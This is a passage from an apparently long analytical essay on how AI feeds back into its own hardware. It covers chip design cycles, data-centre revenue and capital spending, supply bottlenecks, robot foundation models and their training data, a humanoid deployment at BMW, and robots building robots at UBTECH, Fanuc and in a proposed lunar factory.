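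A chip company with a 30-month design cycle can release a chip every year by keeping two or three designs in progress at once. Faster design would make each chip more up to date, even if it did not lead to more frequent releases. The company's engineers now have to guess what AI models will look like 30 months ahead, but with a 12-month cycle they could design for models that already exist or are close to release.

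Better verification could also shorten manufacturing. Suppose that second runs to correct design errors account for an average of three of the 12 months. AI that caught all of these errors before fabrication would cut manufacturing to nine months. This would shorten the whole cycle by a tenth if design takes 18 months, or by a quarter if design is instant.

Even a chip that takes a week to design needs its own masks, which can cost tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced processes. Goldie expects cheap design to make custom chips worthwhile for many more uses. That seems likely for older processes, where masks are much cheaper. For the most advanced processes, a customer would still have to sell enough chips to pay for the masks and compete for factory capacity.

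## Data centres: AI revenue that pays for more hardware

So far AI has probably done more for its own hardware by attracting money than by designing chips. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend much of their revenue and investor funding on renting computing power from cloud companies, which buy the chips, buildings and electricity.

### Revenue, spending and chip sales

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. OpenAI's accounts are private, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors, such as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

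| Measure | Amount | Growth | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 12-fold in a year | Yes |
| Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% in a quarter | No |
| OpenAI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | About 50% in a quarter | No, press reports |
| Nvidia data-centre sales, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 110% in a year | No |
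| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, third quarter of 2026 | About $210 billion | 84% in a year | No |

American rules require companies applying for a listing to have their annual accounts audited, but not their quarterly results. *From record IPO to market surge*, published by Israel National News, gives the third-quarter figure for Anthropic. The chip sales figure comes from NVIDIA.

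Developers often quote "annualised" revenue, which is even less reliable. OpenAI calculates it by adding a yearly projection of recent usage to its subscription income. This figure was $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and almost 20 per cent below OpenAI's own target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Reuters could not verify this, but The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that a Reuters source had also put the September figure at $50 billion.

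At the start of 2026, the four large cloud companies planned to spend at least $640 billion on capital projects that year. After their first-quarter results, the planned total was about $725 billion, and Amazon and Alphabet then raised their plans further. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total as of October at $720–740 billion. These sums include warehouses and ordinary servers as well as AI hardware.

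### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's revenue covered about 97 per cent of its costs in the third quarter, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss of $80.7 billion widely reported in October is misleading, because $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and these rose in value as the company did.

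OpenAI, by contrast, lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, so its sales covered less than half of its costs. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, puts the loss at $13.5 billion, including pay in shares. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, even if its revenue triples to $105 billion as it forecasts.

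The cloud companies pay for most of the hardware, largely out of profits from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software. In the first nine months of 2026 the four spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment and took in $498 billion of cash from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. (Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion of spending for the same nine months, probably because he treats leased equipment differently.)

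The companies don't publish separate accounts for AI, but their cloud revenue gives a rough upper limit on how much investment AI customers could have paid for. Amazon's cloud revenue was $46 billion in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft's Azure brought in $33.2 billion and Google Cloud $30.7 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. If 60 per cent of the total remained after running costs, that left $66 billion. Even if every cloud customer had come for AI, this would have covered less than two fifths of the roughly $172 billion the three companies invested. The estimate excludes any advertising sales that AI adds, which could be large at Google and are the main return Meta can hope for in the short run.

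Companies increasingly rely on outside money to pay for hardware that their revenue doesn't cover. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months. Meta plans to sell up to $95 billion of shares, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers.

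Some of the investors are also suppliers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell AI chips, offered to buy up to $5 billion of Meta's shares. Together with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, they also took part in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares. A chipmaker that invests in a customer gets some of the money back as sales. The customer receives the chips and uses them, so the demand is real. But if the customer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its future sales.

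### What a dollar of hardware has to earn

Suppose that a dollar of hardware brings in the same revenue R every year for N years, starting a year after the purchase, and is then worthless. A share m of the revenue remains after electricity, staff and other running costs. If the owner wants to increase hardware spending at a rate g every year and pay for it entirely from the earnings of earlier hardware, then

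R = g / (m · (1 − (1 + g)^(−N)))

With no growth, this reduces to 1/(m · N). With a hardware life of five years and a margin of 60 per cent, it gives:

| Yearly growth in hardware spending | Revenue needed per dollar of hardware, per year |
|---|---|
| None | $0.33 |
| 10% | $0.44 |
| 30% | $0.68 |
| 80% | $1.41 |

The same formula works for an investor who wants a return of g on a single purchase, so earning 10 per cent a year also takes 44 cents. If the chips last only three years, the figure rises to 67 cents. If they last five years but the margin is 40 per cent, it is 66 cents. With a three-year life and a 40 per cent margin, it is just over a dollar. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, which lowers the average for the data centre as a whole.

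When customers buy AI services from a developer that rents computing from a cloud company, they have to pay more than the cloud company receives. Anthropic spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would need 80 cents of sales to pay a cloud company 44 cents.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google invested about $414 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Their cloud revenue in the third quarter was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier, or $157 billion at a yearly rate. That is 38 cents of new yearly revenue per dollar invested.

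This comparison is crude. Much of the new equipment wasn't running yet, which makes the ratio too low, but leaving out the companies' spending in late 2025 and counting customers who had no interest in AI both make it too high. On the assumptions above, 38 cents would pay back the hardware with a return of 4 or 5 per cent a year, and would let spending grow only at that rate without other funding. Actual spending grew by more than 80 per cent. AI revenue does help pay for more hardware, but on these numbers it could not sustain that growth alone, and most of the present speed comes from other profits and from investors' expectations.

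### From orders to machines

Higher spending doesn't always mean more hardware. If spending rises by 84 per cent and prices rise by 20 per cent, buyers get only 53 per cent more equipment. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so a change in its prices could alter how much hardware a budget buys without any change in factory output. But newer chips do more work per dollar, which is the main reason the world's AI computing power has grown faster than spending on it.

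Equipment shortages sometimes limit spending even when companies have the money. Fitzgerald notes that in October Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

**Memory** is among the parts in shortest supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities, and Micron has said that making it takes about three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. When these companies shifted production to memory for AI, ordinary memory became scarce too. SK Hynix had found buyers for all of its 2026 output by October 2025, and the research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary memory almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

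Nvidia responded by ordering years ahead. Its commitments to buy supplies and factory capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and the latest increase came mostly from multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Only $69 billion of the total is due by late January 2027. The contracts give memory makers a reason to build factories but don't make construction much faster. Micron began building a factory in Idaho in 2023 and expected its first wafers in mid-2027. It broke ground on another in New York in January 2026 and did not expect output there until about 2030.

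**Gas turbines** have a similar queue. Data centres need power around the clock, and many developers want their own gas plants because the grid can't connect them soon enough. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It planned to raise production to 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026 and 24 by 2028, so the queue was about four years long. By 2025 American developers were quoting more than $2,000 per kilowatt for a new gas plant, around twice the price a few years earlier.

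Turbine makers could build more factories, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said in 2025 that it aimed to double its capacity. But in the early 2000s, a rush of American orders collapsed and left turbine makers with factories they didn't need. A factory takes years to pay for itself, so they have good reason to expand less than current orders would justify.

Other equipment has its own delays. Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory on a shared base, was the main constraint on AI chips in 2023. TSMC set out to double its capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, which shows that some bottlenecks can ease within a year or two. Delays are longer for transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and a data centre. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025, with prices 77 per cent above their 2019 level. Grid connections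 can take longer than any of the equipment. Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centres, in Virginia, warned in 2024 that the biggest new sites might wait up to seven years to be connected.

A data centre can't open until its last essential part arrives, so doubling the supply of chips achieves little at a site that is waiting for a transformer. AI could shorten some of these delays, for instance by speeding up the engineering studies utilities do before connecting a large customer. But it can't yet wind transformer coils or cast turbine blades, which skilled workers do in specialised factories.

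### Build-out or bubble

The best evidence that the build-out will last is that customers are using the hardware and paying for it. Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold in a year while its operating loss stayed small. Revenue at the three big cloud businesses grew by 39 to 103 per cent. Nvidia says that its large cloud customers put its latest Vera Rubin systems into use within about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

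Share prices of chip and infrastructure companies fell in the autumn, but that doesn't necessarily mean demand is ending. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes the investment manager Gavin Ezekowitz, who thinks investors are shifting from paying for compute at any cost to valuing what companies achieve with it.

The case for a bubble rests on the gap between planned spending and revenue. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, or nearly $190 billion a year if spread over four years. It expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, and its forecast that revenue will triple in 2027 looks optimistic after two months without growth. Oracle and Nvidia depend on OpenAI as a large customer, so its problems would affect them too.

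AI companies also need more outside money just as investors are becoming more hesitant. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow. The biggest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, and OpenAI has had to shrink its latest funding round. Anthropic's shares opened well above their offer price in November, fell below it, and were 45 per cent above it in December. Nothing in the company's accounts could explain such swings in a few weeks, which suggests that investors have little idea what future AI revenue is worth.

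Investors in data centres could lose money and still leave behind useful infrastructure. Telecoms companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s and many went bankrupt, but the fibre later carried the internet's growing traffic. Data-centre buildings and power lines could also be reused. Chips lose most of their value within several years, so anyone who buys them cheaply after a crash has much less time to find a use for them.

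A fall in investment would slow the growth of computing power long before it reduced the total. Suppose hardware lasts five years and spending has been growing by 80 per cent a year. If spending then halves and stays at that level, the stock of working hardware, measured by what it cost, still grows by 19 per cent in the first year, 13 per cent in the second and 7 per cent in the third. It starts to shrink in the fourth, when the large purchases of the boom years begin to wear out. Lower hardware prices would offset part of the fall in spending, and Nvidia's margins are high enough to allow large price cuts.

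Developers would feel a downturn sooner. A company that relies on new capital, as OpenAI does, would have to cut its research or raise its prices within months, while one that covers its costs from revenue could take advantage of cheaper compute. The damage to manufacturing would last longest. Memory and turbine makers would cancel expansions, and if demand for AI then recovered, developers would again have to wait years for new factories.

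## Robots that improve from the data they collect

Hardly any records exist of the motor commands needed to fold a shirt, so more computing power alone won't teach a robot to do it. Robot companies hope to collect such records from robots at work and use them to train better models, which would let robots do more work and collect more records. Parts of this feedback loop already operate within individual companies. But some of the largest gains up to 2026 came from recordings of people made with wearable devices, and working robots contributed little to those gains.

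### From language models to robot arms

Engineers used to program a robot for one task at a time, or train a small neural network on that task alone. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model that had already learned from internet images and text and training it further on robot recordings, with each movement written as a string of numbers that the model processed like words. RT-2 could follow instructions about objects that appeared in none of the robot recordings, because it had learned about them from the web data. Most robot foundation models are now trained this way, and researchers call them vision-language-action models.

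Robotics benefits directly from progress in language models. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes π0.7, a robot model that the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026. The larger part of π0.7 is Gemma3, an open language model from Google with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A second network with 860 million parameters produces the robot's movements.

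Such a model controls a robot in a repeating cycle:

1. The robot sends in its latest camera images, the positions of its joints and an instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster".
2. The language-model part converts all of this into numbers that represent the scene and the task.
3. The smaller network turns those numbers into a short series of target positions for every joint. A robot with two six-jointed arms needs 14 numbers per time step, including one for each gripper.
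4. The motors carry out the movements, the cameras take new images, and the cycle starts again, so the robot can react if the mug slips.

Step 3 often uses a method called flow matching. During training, the computer mixes a recorded movement *a* with random numbers *z* to get (1 − t)·z + t·a, where t is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction a − z. In use, the network starts from random numbers and follows its predictions in small steps until it reaches a movement. This is useful when a task has several right answers, because the network can produce one of them instead of their average. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement would drive the arm into the cup.

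Large neural networks run slowly, and the delay can make a robot drop things. For Gemini Robotics, introduced in 2025, Google DeepMind ran the large network in a data centre and a small one on the robot. This cut the delay between image and movement to about a quarter of a second. With at most 100 demonstrations of each task, the model succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on seven of eight short tasks.

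### Where the training data come from

Remote operation gives the most exact data. A person steers the robot with a copy of its arms or a virtual-reality headset, while a computer records the images and every joint position. Each person needs a robot and can produce only one hour of data per hour of work.

Recording people directly is cheaper. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, volunteers in Daniela Rus's laboratory chop vegetables and pour liquids while sensors record their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure. Human hands differ from robot grippers, so the model still has to learn how its own robot moves. Internet video is more plentiful but doesn't record forces or exact positions.

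In simulation, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything. This works well for walking and flying. Gripping is much harder to simulate because it depends on friction and on tiny deformations where the fingers touch the object, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass.

AI now does some of the work of setting up robots' practice in simulation. Simulated robots learn by reinforcement learning, as AlphaChip does, and engineers usually write the reward formula by hand. In 2023 researchers at Nvidia and several universities built Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 writes the formula. GPT-4 proposed several formulas based on the simulator's code and a description of the task. Eureka trained a simulated robot with each one and returned the results to GPT-4, which used them to write the next set. Across 29 simulated environments, Eureka's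 formulas beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of tasks. A follow-up project used the same approach to train a four-legged robot in simulation, and the robot then walked on a real yoga ball. Like AlphaEvolve, Eureka depends on a fast automatic test, so it helps least with the gripping tasks that simulators get wrong.

### Learning from practice

A robot that only imitates people has trouble recovering from its own mistakes. A small error puts it in a position that the demonstrations didn't cover, where its next movement is likely to be worse. The robot also can't learn to work faster than the people it imitates.

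*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), the best peer-reviewed study so far of robots learning from experience, tackles both problems with a method called RECAP. The robot attempts the task, a person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to show how to recover. A second network, the value function, learns from all these recordings to predict how much longer the task will take.

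That prediction can be used to grade single movements. Suppose the value function predicts 60 more seconds for folding a shirt. If a five-second movement brings the prediction down to 50, the robot is five seconds ahead of the original prediction. If the movement instead crumples the shirt and the prediction rises to 80, the robot is 25 seconds behind. The researchers add the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the recording and train the model on both good and bad movements. In use, the robot is given the "positive" label and produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

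On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of items completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

This is good evidence that a robot's own attempts can improve its performance at a given task. But people still judged every attempt, and the researchers trained a separate model for each task, so practice at making espresso did not improve performance at laundry. π0.7 partly fixes this. Physical Intelligence labels recordings by speed and quality, which lets it train one model on clumsy attempts as well as good ones. The company reports that this model does as well as the earlier single-task models at laundry, espresso and boxes.

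### What the data loop needs

*Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026) describes a version of the loop in which better models make robots more useful, which attracts investment. The investment pays for more and better hardware, which collects more data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a shorter cycle at its partner companies. Their staff record people doing the task, train a model on the recordings and try it on the robot, then choose the next recordings according to what went wrong. One partner, Almond, wants its two-armed robot to build itself eventually. After four days of such cycles, the robot could remove rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly.

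Robots can improve from the data they collect at work only if they are useful enough to deploy before they are fully reliable. Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, which is acceptable because a person can pick it up. A robot that dropped patients that often would not be deployed, so it could not collect the data it needed to improve.

The cost of correcting errors decides how many such jobs exist. Suppose a robot handles 150 items an hour and each failure takes two minutes of a remote operator's time:

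| Success rate | Robots one operator can look after | Failures recorded in 1,000 robot-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 7,500 |
| 99% | 20 | 1,500 |
| 99.9% | 200 | 150 |

These are upper limits, since several robots may fail at once. When the success rate rises from 95 to 99.9 per cent, supervision becomes fifty times cheaper, which is a strong reason to buy more robots. But each robot also records a fiftieth as many failures, which tend to be the most instructive recordings. The fleet would have to grow fifty-fold to keep recording failures at the same rate.

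Finally, what a robot learns in one job has to carry over to others, or the loop ends with the first job. The evidence is promising but hard to interpret. π0.7 folded T-shirts successfully 80 per cent of the time on industrial arms for which Physical Intelligence had no folding data, about as well as experienced human operators on their first try with those arms. It put a sweet potato into an air fryer in 5 per cent of attempts without guidance and 95 per cent with step-by-step instructions, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The Decoder points out that the training data already included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence concedes that the dataset is too large for anyone to be certain which tasks are new.

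### Whether more data makes better robots

The largest published experiments on this question come from Generalist, another American start-up. For *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), it trained copies of a model on different amounts of general data, then trained all of them on the same 16 sets of tasks. The copies given more general data predicted the next movement more accurately on all 16. They also succeeded more often on real robots, in tests where the evaluators did not know which model was running. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

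The error followed a power law,

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of general data and D_c and α are constants for each task. Laws of this kind make progress predictable but expensive. If α were 0.2, for example, doubling the data would cut the error by 13 per cent, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data. Generalist also found that variety and quality mattered more than sheer volume, so a thousand robots doing the same job would be worth much less than the formula suggests.

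Its next model, described in Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026), had over half a million hours of general data, up from 270,000. With about one hour of robot data for each task, it reached these success rates:

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first and second columns shows how much general data helps. The difference with GEN-1 is harder to attribute to any one cause, because Generalist also changed its training methods and added learning from the robot's own attempts. The company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and says that other tasks fall short of 99 per cent.

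In August 2026 Generalist reported in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that a robot could copy a new task from a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. This worked 59 per cent of the time across ten short tasks, or 83 per cent after very brief training on five minutes of data. If the result holds elsewhere, starting a robot on a new job would become much cheaper, and companies could use robots for more kinds of work.

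None of this is yet the loop that robot companies describe, in which robots in use collect the data that improves them. The general data for GEN-0 and GEN-1 came from people who wore recording devices as they worked, and included none from robots. Generalist's results provide evidence of what varied data can do, but little evidence about whether robots in use can supply it.

### What outsiders measured in 2026

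The broadest outside test gave much lower numbers. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent robots to 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, where operators made up tasks from whatever was at hand. Two models attempted each task one after the other, and the operator didn't know which was which. In 5,699 such comparisons, no model completed more than 13 per cent of the tasks in any category, such as stacking or opening things. The success rate was 30.7 per cent on tasks that the operators rated easy and 0.4 per cent on those they rated hardest.

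The models did far better in a second test, where each of them first trained on 100 demonstrations of the exact task, recorded on the same robot in the same place:

| Robot | Best model | Average success on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82% |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5 | 84% |
| YAM, two arms | π0.5 | 94% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | None | 0% |

Even then, skills were uneven across tasks. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer every time but never got a marker into its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker away 88 per cent of the time.

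These tests covered five open models but not GEN-1 or π0.7, so the newest company models may well do better. One of the authors, Haoquan Fang, also seems to have led the work on MolmoAct2, which beat the other four in the first test, though hiding the models' names from the operators makes bias less likely.

Nguyen and colleagues also let three general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) control the robots. In 901 comparisons with the specialised robot models, they got further 394 times, did worse 265 times and tied 242 times. I would not have expected that result from the data-loop argument, because it means progress in general AI can improve robots without more robot data.

 

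Simulated tests are a poor substitute for such trials. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), π0.5 completes 97 per cent of tasks on one popular simulated benchmark and 41 per cent on another. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the scores of six models differ by less than two percentage points under clean conditions but differ widely when conditions vary. Factory cameras eventually get bumped, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that moving a camera or changing the starting position usually harms performance more than changing the lighting or background.

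### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the best-known argument that a lack of data will hold robots back. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset from remotely operated robots held about one year of movements and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

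Goldberg doesn't expect simulation or internet video to close the data gap in robotics soon. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can reliably recover exact finger movements from it. Goldberg wants companies to combine learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become good enough to sell and can collect data while they work. Ambi, which Goldberg co-founded, used this approach to gather 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages.

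Recordings of people have since changed this calculation. Generalist's half a million hours of data equal 57 years, and in late 2025 it was adding 10,000 hours a week, or 59 years of data per year. At that rate, closing the gap would still take about 1,700 years. But Generalist's total nearly doubled in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1. If it kept doubling every six months, it would pass 100,000 years of data after eleven more doublings, which would take five and a half years.

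The full 100,000 years is 876 million hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, that would cost about $17.5 billion, a twelfth of what the four big cloud companies invested in the third quarter of 2026, so money would not rule it out. Getting enough variety in the data would be harder than paying the wages. The target is also uncertain. Robot models may need far less than 100,000 years of movement because they start from language models already trained on internet data, or they may need kinds of data, such as touch, that most recordings lack.

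In a public debate in 2025, Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued that data gives robots the experience they need to cope with unpredictable settings. Tedrake described robots that, as their training data grew, began to recover from errors without being specially programmed to do so. Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, answered that without mathematical models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". The results of 2026 favour Rus and Tedrake on how much robots can learn, while Kaelbling's worry about sudden failures applies most strongly in factories.

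### Ten-hour shifts at Spartanburg

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, used its Figure 02 robot in BMW's plant at Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed three at a time on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Each part had to be within 5 millimetres of its target.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays over an 11-month deployment, running for more than 1,250 hours and loading more than 90,000 parts. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, written for BMW, gives the same number of cars but a deployment of ten months. The robot contributed about three parts to each car.

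BMW's line required a full cycle of 84 seconds. Figure's totals average about 150 seconds of running time for every three parts, but the robot wasn't necessarily too slow, because it may have spent much of that time waiting for the line and the total may include early tests. Figure also aimed for more than 99 per cent correct loads and no human interventions per shift, but neither account gives the rates it achieved.

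The forearm broke down most often because it packed motors, electronics and moving cables into a small, hot space. For the next robot, Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. BMW has given Figure 03 a different job at Spartanburg, sorting mixed parts into the order workers will need them. This is a feedback loop from use to design, but each cycle takes a hardware generation. Neither company says how much the recordings from the plant improved the AI model.

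Figure's targets also show how far robots still have to go. A ten-hour shift fits about 430 cycles of 84 seconds. If a robot handled 99 per cent of loads correctly, it would get about four wrong per shift, and only about one shift in 75 would be free of errors. If every error needed a person, the robot would have to fail no more than once in about 8,400 loads to get through 95 per cent of its shifts without help.

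A robot that noticed and fixed its own mistakes could manage with a higher error rate. GEN-1 shows some of this ability when it puts down a slipping washer and grasps it again. Long runs without failure are also encouraging, but after 200 successful boxes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

Getting from one failure in 100 loads to one in 8,400 would take between six and seven halvings of the failure rate, each about as large as the best gains from practice with π∗0.6. The later halvings would also take longer, because the robot would have fewer failures to learn from. At one failure in 8,400 loads, it would record a failure about once every 20 shifts.

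## Factories where robots help build robots

A robot that can carry parts in a car plant can also do so in a robot factory. On 12 September 2026 UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, started production at a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, where its own robots do some of the work. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the plant has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes. If robots could do nearly all the work of making robots, the supply of factory workers would no longer limit how many robots there are, but the Liuzhou plant is far from that level of automation.

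### What the robots do in Liuzhou

At UBTECH's humanoid robot factory, the company's Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 robots take boxes off pallets, stack them, load parts and carry them around the plant. Driverless vehicles and forklifts help with the transport. In final assembly, robot arms help workers fasten the more than 2,000 screws in each humanoid, according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. People and specialised machines still do much of the precision assembly, according to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*.

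MixNews notes that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its own robots do. The share is probably small. According to MERICS's *UBTech*, the company admitted in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker, and it hopes to reach 80 per cent by 2027. The German company Agile Robots also uses robots to assemble robots in Munich, but people still build the hands and do the final assembly, Koetsier (2026) reports in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*.

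### Ten minutes between robots

A ten-minute interval doesn't mean that UBTECH can build a robot in ten minutes. Many robots are in the factory at once, each at a different stage. Testing alone takes more than four hours per robot, according to Global Times' *Robots building robots*, so a plant that finishes one every ten minutes has to test at least 24 at a time. In general,

robots in progress = time each robot spends in the factory / interval between finished robots

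If assembly and testing together took 20 working hours, there would be 120 unfinished robots in the building.

Yearly output also depends on how many hours a factory runs, not just on the interval between finished robots. At one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. Another Chinese factory, run by Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision, finishes a robot only every 30 minutes, but Fox News gives it the same yearly capacity, which would require three times as many hours. Leju also has a pilot line in Shenzhen that assembles a robot in two hours and can make 500 to 1,000 a year, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026). A line that built one robot at a time during ordinary working hours would make about that many.

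UBTECH will also need customers. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, less than a fifth of the new plant's planned rate. Sales were about 20 times higher than a year earlier, so the plant could reach capacity quickly. For now, though, a shortage of orders seems more likely to limit production than a shortage of workers.

### Fanuc's robot factories

The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to make robots for decades. In 1980 it announced a factory near Mount Fuji in which 100 supervisory staff would make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year. Within five years, 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce, were to make $300 million worth. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who reported these plans, expected a feedback loop to follow. Robots would make robots cheaper, cheaper robots would be worth using in more places, and the added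 demand would pay for more automation. They compared this to the use of computers in making computers.

FANUC has automated much of the work in its factories. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes a visit to the company's site, where more than 2,700 robots worked in 20 factories and a crowd of visitors turned and stared when they saw a single worker. Modern Machine Shop's *FANUC Announces Production Of 750,000th Robot* calls the factories "fully automated", but FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* describes less complete automation. Robots machine parts unattended through nights and weekends, while workers and robots together assemble machine-tool spindles and the heavy parts of other products. The company describes automatic transport and testing in the robot factory but doesn't say who does the assembly.

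Fanuc's robots help make the motors, amplifiers and controllers that go into new robots, whereas UBTECH's mostly move parts that have already been made. Even so, world production of robot arms has grown slowly, taking about eight years to double. Around the time of its 750,000th robot, Fanuc was making about 8,000 robots a month with capacity for 11,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750000th robot*, so it could have built more if customers had wanted them. Robot labour makes robots cheaper to build, but the feedback loop also depends on new jobs that the cheaper robots can do, and for most of Fanuc's history those jobs were mainly in car and electronics plants.

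### Closure and the lunar factory

A productive system's closure is the share of its own parts and construction work that it supplies. The idea was central to a 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Its robots would dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, make them into parts and assemble those to expand the factory. Freitas and Zachary, who worked on the same design, assumed that the seed could make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

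A closed system has to supply its own materials, energy and control. For parts, it must be able to make every kind it contains, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. This is harder than it sounds because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose the factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, machines with *r* further kinds. Those machines add 1,000 · r kinds, the machines that make them add 1,000 · r², and so on. The total is

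1,000 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the factory ends up with 2,000 kinds of part, and with r = 0.9 it has 10,000. If r is 1 or more, the number of kinds grows without limit. A closed factory therefore has to use a small set of versatile machines to make a large number of parts, including the parts for those machines.

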